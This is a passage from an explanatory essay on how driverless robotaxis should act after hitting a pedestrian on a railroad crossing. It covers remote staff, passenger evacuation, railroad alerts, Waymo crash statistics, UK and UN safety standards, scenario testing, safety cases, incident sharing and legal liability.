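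A safer design would treat the remote staff's answer as evidence that could be wrong. Suppose the car estimates a 30% chance that the pedestrian is underneath. If staff miss one trapped person in five and raise a false alarm one time in ten, a "No" should lower that estimate to about 9%. With the lights off and a 1% chance of a train, the illustrative harm values from the break-even calculation make driving forward the better choice only if the chance of someone being underneath is below 2%. Since 9% is above that threshold, the car should stay still.

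Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said the company's cars safely handle thousands of school-bus encounters a week. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* adds that Waymo refused the school district's request to suspend service while school buses were running. NHTSA's November inquiry into the recall covers 2,895 cars, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

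According to Waymo's letter, staff who make a mistake immediately lose their certification and must retrain. This may reduce errors, but it doesn't stop a car from acting on a single wrong answer. A car at a school bus could get a second worker's answer with only a few seconds' delay, but a car on a track with the lights flashing may not have time to do so.

### The San Francisco power outage

During the San Francisco outage of December 2025, too many cars requested help at once. Lung and Carlson (2026), in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?*, attribute the blocked streets to software confused by the missing traffic lights. According to Waymo's more specific account, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day but sometimes requested confirmation from staff that it was safe to go. The outage caused a spike in these requests, and the backlog left some cars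 waiting in the road.

Suppose 800 cars request help in the same minute, each request takes 30 seconds of a worker's time, and all 70 staff are free. The staff can answer 140 requests a minute, so the last car in the queue would wait about six minutes.

Waymo now sends its cars information about power cuts, which should reduce the number of these requests. The company also promised to improve its emergency procedures. Zoox tracks how busy its staff are and, when they are stretched, calls in more people or reduces the number of robotaxis available. Reducing the fleet prevents some future requests, but staff still have to answer requests from cars already on the road.

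Waymo cars blocked San Francisco streets again on 4 July 2026. Mayor Daniel Lurie said they struggled as crowds and traffic grew, and became stuck in travel lanes by the end of the fireworks (Barmann, 2026, *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle*). He wants companies to show that their cars can handle such events before deploying them. Waymo replied that it had successfully served other big events, including the Super Bowl. It isn't clear whether a shortage of remote staff contributed this time.

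An earthquake could stop hundreds of cars and overload the phone network at the same time. Operators should therefore help any car on a railroad track first, and the car needs a plan that works if nobody answers.

### What passengers can do

Passengers are already at the scene, so they can get themselves out of danger, look under the car and tell remote staff what they find. In Phoenix and San Diego, passengers reportedly got out on their own.

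Getting out isn't always possible or safe. In May 2026, Elliot Slade and his fiancée were in a Waymo car that drove through cones into a freeway construction zone and sped up. ABC7's *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone* (2026) reports that a highway patrol car followed them and officers shouted at the Waymo to stop. The same month, two vandals attacked a stationary Waymo car in San Francisco while Sherman Watson was in the front passenger seat. Barmann reports that for about ten minutes Watson couldn't sound the horn or get customer service to move the car, while the attackers shattered the windscreen.

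Waymo riders can press a button to request that the car pull over, but the software determines when and where it stops. An instant emergency stop might have helped Slade, although stopping in a freeway lane is also risky. At a crossing, a frightened rider could use it to stop the car on the rails. A better design would stop the car at once on most roads but let it finish crossing a track first, unless someone was in the way.

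In the crossing case, the car should unlock its doors and play a recorded message as soon as it has stopped, because a live worker might take several seconds to connect. If the lights are off, the passengers should leave immediately. If the lights are already flashing, the message should tell them to leave only if they have time to get clear.

The message should also tell passengers where to go. Operation Lifesaver, an American rail-safety charity, advises people to move away from the track and towards the oncoming train, at an angle of about 45 degrees, because a collision throws wreckage forward. Someone walking fast along that line, at 1.5 metres per second, would be more than 10 metres from the track after ten seconds. But crossing lights don't show which direction the train is coming from, so if the car can't detect the train, it should just tell passengers to get away from the track.

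Passengers who run from the car may leave a door open. In early 2026, Waymo was paying delivery couriers in Atlanta to shut doors that riders had left open, because its cars can't drive with a door open. On a crossing, an open door could trap the car in front of a train with the pedestrian still underneath. Doors that close by themselves would solve this. Until cars have them, the message should ask the last passenger to shut the door.

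Some passengers can't follow a recorded message. A small child or a sleeping rider may need a live voice, and a blind rider may need directions. Remote staff can help if they have sound and a view of the cabin, but they can't lift a child out of a car seat.

### Stopping the train

American railroads must post a blue sign at most public crossings. The sign shows an emergency telephone number and a code that identifies the crossing. When someone reports a vehicle on the track, federal rules require the railroad to promptly contact every train authorised to use the crossing, but they don't set a limit in seconds.

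Suppose a train's engineer applies the brakes two minutes after the call begins. A freight train that is traveling at 55 miles an hour and needs a mile to stop must start braking a mile from the crossing, a distance it would cover in 65 seconds at full speed. The caller therefore has to start about three minutes before the train would arrive, when it is almost three miles away. The crossing lights may give only 20 seconds of warning, so a call that starts when they first flash is far too late.

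A call to the railroad is much more useful while the crossing lights are off. If the passengers are out and someone is under the car, holding the trains gives rescuers time to work. A company could speed up the call by storing the telephone number and code for every crossing on its map and automatically alerting the railroad as soon as a car stops on the track.

Such an alert can help even when the train can't stop in time. If the engineer starts braking 45 seconds before the train would have reached the crossing, and the train slows steadily at a rate that would stop it in a mile, it arrives about 13 seconds later than it otherwise would, at 31 miles an hour. The extra time is enough for the car to creep four metres off the track.

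None of the seven companies' letters mentions a direct link to railroads, though Markey didn't ask about one. San Diego's transit agency said it was in contact with Waymo after the November incident, but that doesn't show that Waymo could have warned the agency's control centre in time. Talk1370 reports that the NTSB is also reviewing cases of vehicles driving past lowered crossing arms in Austin, so railroads and autonomous vehicle companies have good reason to set up such links.

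### What has to stay in the car

Engineers, regulators and the public can make some decisions long before the trip, because they don't depend on the details of a particular collision. These include whether a car may break a gate to escape a train, and how to weigh the passengers' safety against the pedestrian's.

Once the lights flash, the car has to set a deadline for outside help. With the minimum warning, a car that has to creep off the track can wait only about seven seconds. An answer that arrives by then can improve the car's estimates, but after that the planner has to act without it. Germany requires a remote supervisor to approve a manoeuvre that breaks traffic law. That approval would come too late unless the supervisor answers almost at once or the law accepts approval given in advance.

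With the crossing lights off and the passengers out, people should make most of the decisions. Remote staff can call an ambulance and the railroad while the car stays still, and firefighters can free the pedestrian. But the car still has to watch the crossing lights, because a train may arrive before the railroad can reach its crew. Rescuers will want staff to disable the car so it can't move while someone reaches under it. On a railroad track, staff should do that only after the railroad confirms it is holding the trains.

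## How to tell whether a system handles such cases well enough

Even if a robotaxi company built everything needed to handle the crossing case, a regulator would still have to decide whether the result was good enough for public roads. The regulator could require driverless cars to crash less often than human drivers, to drive as well as a careful and competent human, or to pose no unreasonable risk. A court could also hold them to the duty of care that human drivers owe other people. Each standard requires different evidence, some of which is very hard to get for a rare emergency.

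### Fewer crashes than human drivers

The most detailed crash comparison comes from Waymo. It covers 271.3 million miles that its cars drove without a human driver up to June 2026, on surface streets in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares its cars with everyone who drives a passenger vehicle in the same areas, including drunk or distracted drivers. It weights the human crash rate towards the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, and counts crashes regardless of fault.

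| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Pedestrian injured | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84% to 97% |

The intervals here are based only on the crash counts. They treat the human rate as exact and Waymo's crashes as independent, so they leave out any error in the comparison itself. Unreported human crashes could cause such an error. Waymo assumes that 32% of human injury crashes go unreported and raises the human rate to match. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%.

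Waymo's researchers made these choices, but they published the method in peer-reviewed journals, and anyone can download the data. Their latest peer-reviewed comparison covers 56.7 million miles up to January 2025. Waymo reports 92% fewer crashes with injured pedestrians and 82% fewer with injured cyclists. Little of the difference comes from Waymo's cars being newer. In an insurance study of 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models.

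Deaths are too rare to compare yet. *A Crash Course for Robotaxis*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports two deaths in 200 million Waymo miles up to February 2026. That is 1.0 per 100 million miles, against 1.1 for American traffic as a whole, but two deaths are consistent with a true rate anywhere from 0.1 to 3.6.

The figures also exclude freeway driving, including the driving that led to California's freeway ban. The injury totals leave out dangerous incidents in which no one was hurt. For example, a passenger fled from a car on a track in Phoenix, and a car in Austin stopped a few feet from a train.

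### Why a good average says little about the crossing case

A fleet could fail in the crossing case every time and still have an excellent average safety record. If it met the case once in 100 million miles and always made a choice that seriously injured someone, this would add about 2.7 serious crashes to Waymo's three over 271.3 million miles. The total of 5.7 would still be 90% below the 58 expected from human drivers, compared with 95% below now. If the case came up only once in a billion miles, the reduction would be 94%.

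Counting only the crossing cases avoids this problem, but there are too few of them. If a fleet handles its first five correctly, its true failure rate could still be 45%, because a fleet with that rate would get five in a row right about 5% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 10%, the fleet would need to handle 29 in a row correctly. At one case per billion miles, Waymo's fleet would need about 190 years to encounter that many cases.

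Even then, the result would have no baseline, because nobody knows how often human drivers make the right choice in this situation. Being safer than human drivers on average is a good reason to allow robotaxis on ordinary streets, but it can't show whether they handle the crossing case well.

### A careful and competent driver

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles that aim for driverless cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, a higher standard than the average driver. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles*, published on 17 June 2026, proposes ten principles and sets the standard at "equivalent to" such drivers, the lowest level the Act allows. The consultation closed on 9 September, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*.

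The department considered and rejected a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions, because early British fleets will be too small to produce statistically significant results and collision figures become available only after the minister has authorised a car. The draft instead describes how a car should behave. For example, it should obey traffic law, respond to hazards proactively, act predictably and try to minimise harm to its occupants and everyone else.

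This suits rare emergencies better than a crash rate, because an assessor can judge behaviour in a single test. But the draft doesn't rank the principles. If a robotaxi is between lowered gates with a train coming, the principle on traffic law favours staying and the principle on minimising harm favours breaking the gate. The minister only has to have "particular regard" to the principles, and so could accept breaking the gate, but a manufacturer can't tell from the draft whether the minister will.

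It is also unclear what a careful and competent driver would do with a pedestrian out of sight and the lights flashing. Such a driver would probably have waited for the pedestrian to cross before entering the track. After the collision, the driver might get out and look under the car. The comparison shouldn't make allowances for a robotaxi's inability to do that, because its manufacturer chose to remove the person who could have looked, and a camera or another sensor under the car could do the same job.

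### No unreasonable risk

The United Nations rules on automated driving require a system to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver and to avoid creating unreasonable risk for its occupants or other road users, according to Shoosmiths' *UN automated driving regulation*. The UN's vehicle-regulation forum approved the rules in June 2026, with support from the main car markets. A notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives the countries that signed the underlying agreement six months to object to one of the resulting texts, draft UN Regulation 185. The regulation should take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object.

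GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) records that the drafters chose to rely mainly on the manufacturer's safety management, its written safety case and monitoring on the road, with less weight on pass-or-fail tests. A proposed text in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would also give manufacturers some say in the standard used to judge their systems. It treats the competent and careful driver as a general concept, asks each manufacturer to explain how it applies the concept, and does not presume that any one approach is better.

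ISO 26262, an international standard for the safety of vehicle electronics, defines unreasonable risk as risk judged unacceptable in a given context under society's moral concepts. A company could argue that an emergency it expects once in a billion miles is an acceptable risk even if its cars always choose wrongly. If each one killed one person, these emergencies would add 0.1 deaths per 100 million miles, about a tenth of the American traffic death rate.

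That argument is much weaker if the company could have easily removed most of the risk. Waiting for nearby pedestrians before entering a crossing takes a few seconds, and storing the railroad's emergency number takes almost no effort. Even a small risk can be unreasonable when the precaution against it is this easy. Under this standard, an assessor should ask which precautions the company considered and why it left any out.

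The United States took part in drafting the UN rules, but its own plans are less strict. On 31 July 2026 NHTSA invited comments on new voluntary guidance, which may include a chapter on safety cases, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The comment period runs for a year.

### Waymo's model of an attentive driver

In scenario testing, engineers recreate a dangerous situation in simulation or on a closed track and run the driving system through it. The situations can come from crash records, fleet recordings or an engineer's imagination. Engineers don't have to wait for the event to happen on the road, but they still need to define a good result. Requiring the system to avoid every collision is too strict, because some crashes are unavoidable.

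Waymo runs a simulated human driver, called NIEON ("non-impaired with eyes on the conflict"), through the same scenario for comparison. The researchers use the surprise-based timing of Engström and colleagues to calculate when an attentive person would respond, then simulate the braking or steering. They use the model's impact speed to estimate how badly people would be hurt.

In 2022, Waymo researchers applied the model, which represents a driver who is always sober and looking the right way, to reconstructions of fatal crashes in and around Chandler, Arizona. It replaced the driver who had to respond to someone else's mistake. The model avoided 62.5% of the collisions and reduced the estimated risk of serious injury by 84%. Waymo's software, in the same position, avoided 75% and reduced the risk by 93%. The comparison is demanding because no real driver is always that attentive, but the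 set of crashes was small, and Waymo built both the software and the model.

The model also doesn't cover the decision whether to move after an impact, only the braking and steering before it, and this matters for the crossing case. The model could estimate whether an attentive driver would have hit the pedestrian on the track, but it can't be used to decide whether that driver should then stay there.

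### The Santa Monica collision

The Waymo car that hit a child in Santa Monica in January 2026 was travelling at 17 mph before it braked. *Waymo Probed After Robotaxi Struck Child Near California School* (Insurance Journal, 2026) reports Waymo's claim that the car slowed to under 6 mph before the impact, and that in its peer-reviewed model a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. The NTSB's preliminary account doesn't give an impact speed.

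A difference of 8 miles an hour matters a great deal to a child, but if both drivers brake at 8 metres per second squared, it results from the simulated human starting to brake only about a quarter of a second later than the car did. A human who started braking a third of a second earlier than Waymo assumes would have stopped just short of the child.

The approach speed matters even more. Assuming that Waymo's simulated human starts braking 0.7 seconds after the child appears, the table shows what other drivers would have done from the same distance.

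| Approach speed (mph) | Time before braking (seconds) | Impact speed (mph) |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.70 | 25 |
| 17 | 0.70 | 14 |
| 17 | 0.44 | 6 |
| 17 | 0.37 | Stops just short |
| 15 | 0.70 | 9 |
| 13 | 0.70 | Stops just short |

The calculation is simplified, since real brakes take a moment to reach full force and a slower car gives the child more time to cross. But it shows that the result can depend on which human driver is used for comparison. With the same reaction time, a driver at the 25-mile-an-hour limit would have hit her at full speed, while one who had already slowed to 13 would not have hit her.

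William Riggs, who studies autonomous vehicles at the University of San Francisco, told KQED that Waymo's cars follow the speed limit, unlike many human drivers in school zones. He said that hitting the child at a higher speed would have been much worse (*Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*).

A careful driver would have had several reasons to slow down before the child appeared. According to the NTSB, the collision happened at about 8:30 a.m. in a school zone, roughly 40 feet past where the speed limit rose from 15 to 25 miles an hour. The car had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school. Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane, and the nine-year-old had just got out of the last one. NHTSA also noted other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby.

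A model that begins when the child appears leaves out all of this. NHTSA is asking the better question of whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given the school and the time of day, as quoted in ABC News' *Federal officials investigate after Waymo self-driving vehicle strikes child near elementary school* (2026). The girl reported minor injuries and did not need an ambulance. By early September 2026, the NTSB had not determined a probable cause.

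The choice of starting point would also affect any judgement of the crossing case. The robotaxi may look unlucky if the comparison starts when the pedestrian touches the car, but starting ten seconds earlier may show that it drove onto a railroad track in front of someone hurrying across it.

### Families of simulated variants

Passing a single simulated crossing case is weak evidence, because engineers can tune the car for it. Tuning for a family of variants is harder. Four positions for the pedestrian, five arrival times for the train, three conditions of the passengers and four ways out make 240 combinations. A company that ran each one 100 times would have 24,000 results. It should report them by combination, because an overall average would not show that the car fails every time a child is asleep in the back.

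People will disagree about the right action for some combinations of risks. Engineers can still test whether the car's choices are consistent, which software testers call metamorphic testing. If the car stays still when there is a 20% chance that someone is underneath, it shouldn't drive forward when the chance is 40% and nothing else has changed. If it moves when there is a 30% chance that a train is coming, it shouldn't stay when the chance is 60% and it has the same time to act. Breaking either pattern is a mistake, whatever weights the designers gave to the two risks.

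The main objection is that the simulator may be wrong. A hundred runs without a failure show that the failure rate in that combination is probably below 3%, but only inside the simulator. As with a world model, engineers would have to compare a sample of the results with crash-dummy tests. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that the UN rules will require tests to meet strict credibility criteria. A regulator should also keep some variants secret so companies can't prepare for all of them.

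### Panels of people

When a variant involves a conflict of duties, someone has to judge the car's choice, and driving examiners could do this. Britain's driving-test agency has adapted its examiners' assessment framework to automated vehicles, and the Dutch vehicle authority is considering defining a careful and competent driver as one good enough to enter the country's training programme for examiners. Examiners are well placed to judge whether a car should have entered the crossing, but they have no special authority on how much risk to the pedestrian is acceptable to save two passengers.

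Members of the public can help judge whether a system handles such cases well enough. The Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* reports on six workshops held in three places. Participants found "careful and competent" somewhat ambiguous, but they readily described the driving behaviour they expected. The workshops were about the general standard, so a panel on the crossing case would need much more specific questions.

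The panel should see only what the car could detect at the time. People who know how an event turned out tend to think it was more predictable than it was, so a panel that learns the train never came will probably fault the car for moving.

Panel members will sometimes disagree, and a small panel can make a divided public look united. If nine out of 12 people prefer moving, the share of the whole population who agree could be from 43% to 95%. With 75 out of 100, the range narrows to between 65% and 83%. If the public is split, a regulator can accept either action, as long as the company states its choice in advance. If people agree much more strongly that one action is wrong, such as driving forward over a trapped person when no train is coming, the regulator has a good basis for a firm requirement.

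### Written safety cases

A safety case brings this evidence together. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes it as a structured, evidence-based argument that a vehicle is safe enough to enter the market. For the crossing case, a company might claim that its car will not move after hitting someone unless staying is more dangerous. It would then have to support smaller claims, for example that the car detects contact with a person, keeps track of someone who disappears, and estimates how soon a train will arrive. Each claim needs its own evidence, so an assessor can find the weakest one.

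Waymo says it uses its safety case to decide whether a new version of its software is safe enough to release, then uses its crash record as a check. That is the right order for rare emergencies, because the safety case has to be made before the first one happens.

The obvious weakness of a safety case is that the company writes it for its own product. In 2006, a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. The aircraft had a recent safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that it was full of errors and had been undermined by a widespread assumption that the aircraft was safe anyway. A robotaxi company with an excellent crash record could easily assume that its cars are safe at railroad crossings too.

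Independent assessors reduce this risk, but only if they can see the test results. Companies have a fair reason to keep some material from competitors, such as details of how they train their models. That reason doesn't apply to the policy itself, because a company can publish its break-even table without revealing any code. Assessors can examine the rest in confidence.

### Sharing incidents as airlines do

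A safety case can only cover dangers its writers know about, and other companies may already have encountered some that they don't. About eight months after the Cruise dragging, a Waymo car hit a metal barrier, which hooked onto it. The car tried to pull over and pushed the barrier into five parked vehicles before it stopped. Issues in Science and Technology cites this as evidence that the industry had not learned that a car should hold still after a collision.

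The same essay proposes a system based on aviation. After Air France Flight 447 crashed in 2009, regulators required new stall training for pilots around the world, and Airbus replaced speed sensors on all its aircraft of the affected types. American pilots and controllers can also report near misses confidentially to a system run by NASA. For driverless cars, the essay recommends shared incident categories, reports of near misses as well as crashes, independent analysis of serious cases, and giving NHTSA the power to make every company fix a danger that one of them has revealed.

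With this system, the Phoenix incident would have produced a report even though nobody crashed. NHTSA could then have required every operator to show how its cars get off a railroad track, perhaps before the next such incident in San Diego.

Companies may resist reporting near misses, because the reports could help competitors or appear in lawsuits. Tesla already redacts the descriptions in its crash reports to NHTSA. Aviation safety orders partly address the secrecy problem by defining the unsafe condition and leaving each airline to show that it has resolved it. An order about driverless cars could likewise describe what the car did without describing its software. Confidential reporting eases the fear of lawsuits, but it shouldn't let a company hide an injury, as Cruise tried to do.

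Waymo provides more than 95% of American robotaxi rides, so it would supply most of the reports and receive the fewest from other companies. That is a reason to make sharing compulsory. NHTSA would also need people to read the reports, but it lost a quarter of its staff in 2025.

### Duty of care and who answers for a wrong choice

Koopman and William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, argue in *Winning the Imitation Game* (2023) that the law should treat the software as a "computer driver" with the same duty of care as a human. The manufacturer should be liable if the software drives in a way that would be negligent for a person. Without such a rule, an injured person may have to prove that the product was defective, which can require expensive experts and access to the company's software. Under their rule, a jury could instead compare the car's conduct with that of a reasonable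 driver.

This standard works for rare events because it needs only one case. A company couldn't defend a car that dragged someone off a quiet track by pointing to 271 million good miles. But a court acts after someone is hurt, and it may punish a reasonable decision that turned out badly. On the illustrative numbers used earlier, moving is the correct choice if a train is 60% likely, even if the car crushes someone and no train comes. The company's best defence would be a record of the car's estimates and a policy published beforehand.

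California law makes an allowance for a driver in a sudden emergency that the driver didn't cause. The driver only has to act as a reasonably careful person would have in that emergency, even if another action later looks safer. A robotaxi company deserves less of this allowance than a frightened person, because the software doesn't panic and its engineers had months to consider what a car should do after a collision on a track. The allowance doesn't apply if the car caused the emergency by entering the crossing when it shouldn't have.

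In Britain, responsibility falls on organisations that the government authorises or licenses. The Department for Transport explains that a regulated body must ensure the car continues to meet the legal test for self-driving, while a licensed operator has general responsibility for problems on a trip with nobody in charge inside the car. The 2024 Act also makes it a crime for these organisations to give regulators false safety information or withhold it. Under a 2018 law, the insurer of a self-driving car pays people injured in an accident the car causes, and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault.

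In the crossing case, an injured pedestrian in California would probably sue the robotaxi company, whether the mistake came from the planner or from one of the company's remote workers. The passengers could sue the company as their carrier, and people hurt on the train could sue it too. The company might blame a supplier, or a railroad that ignored an emergency call. If the pedestrian had crossed carelessly, the court could reduce the damages, but the company would still be responsible for what its car did after the collision.
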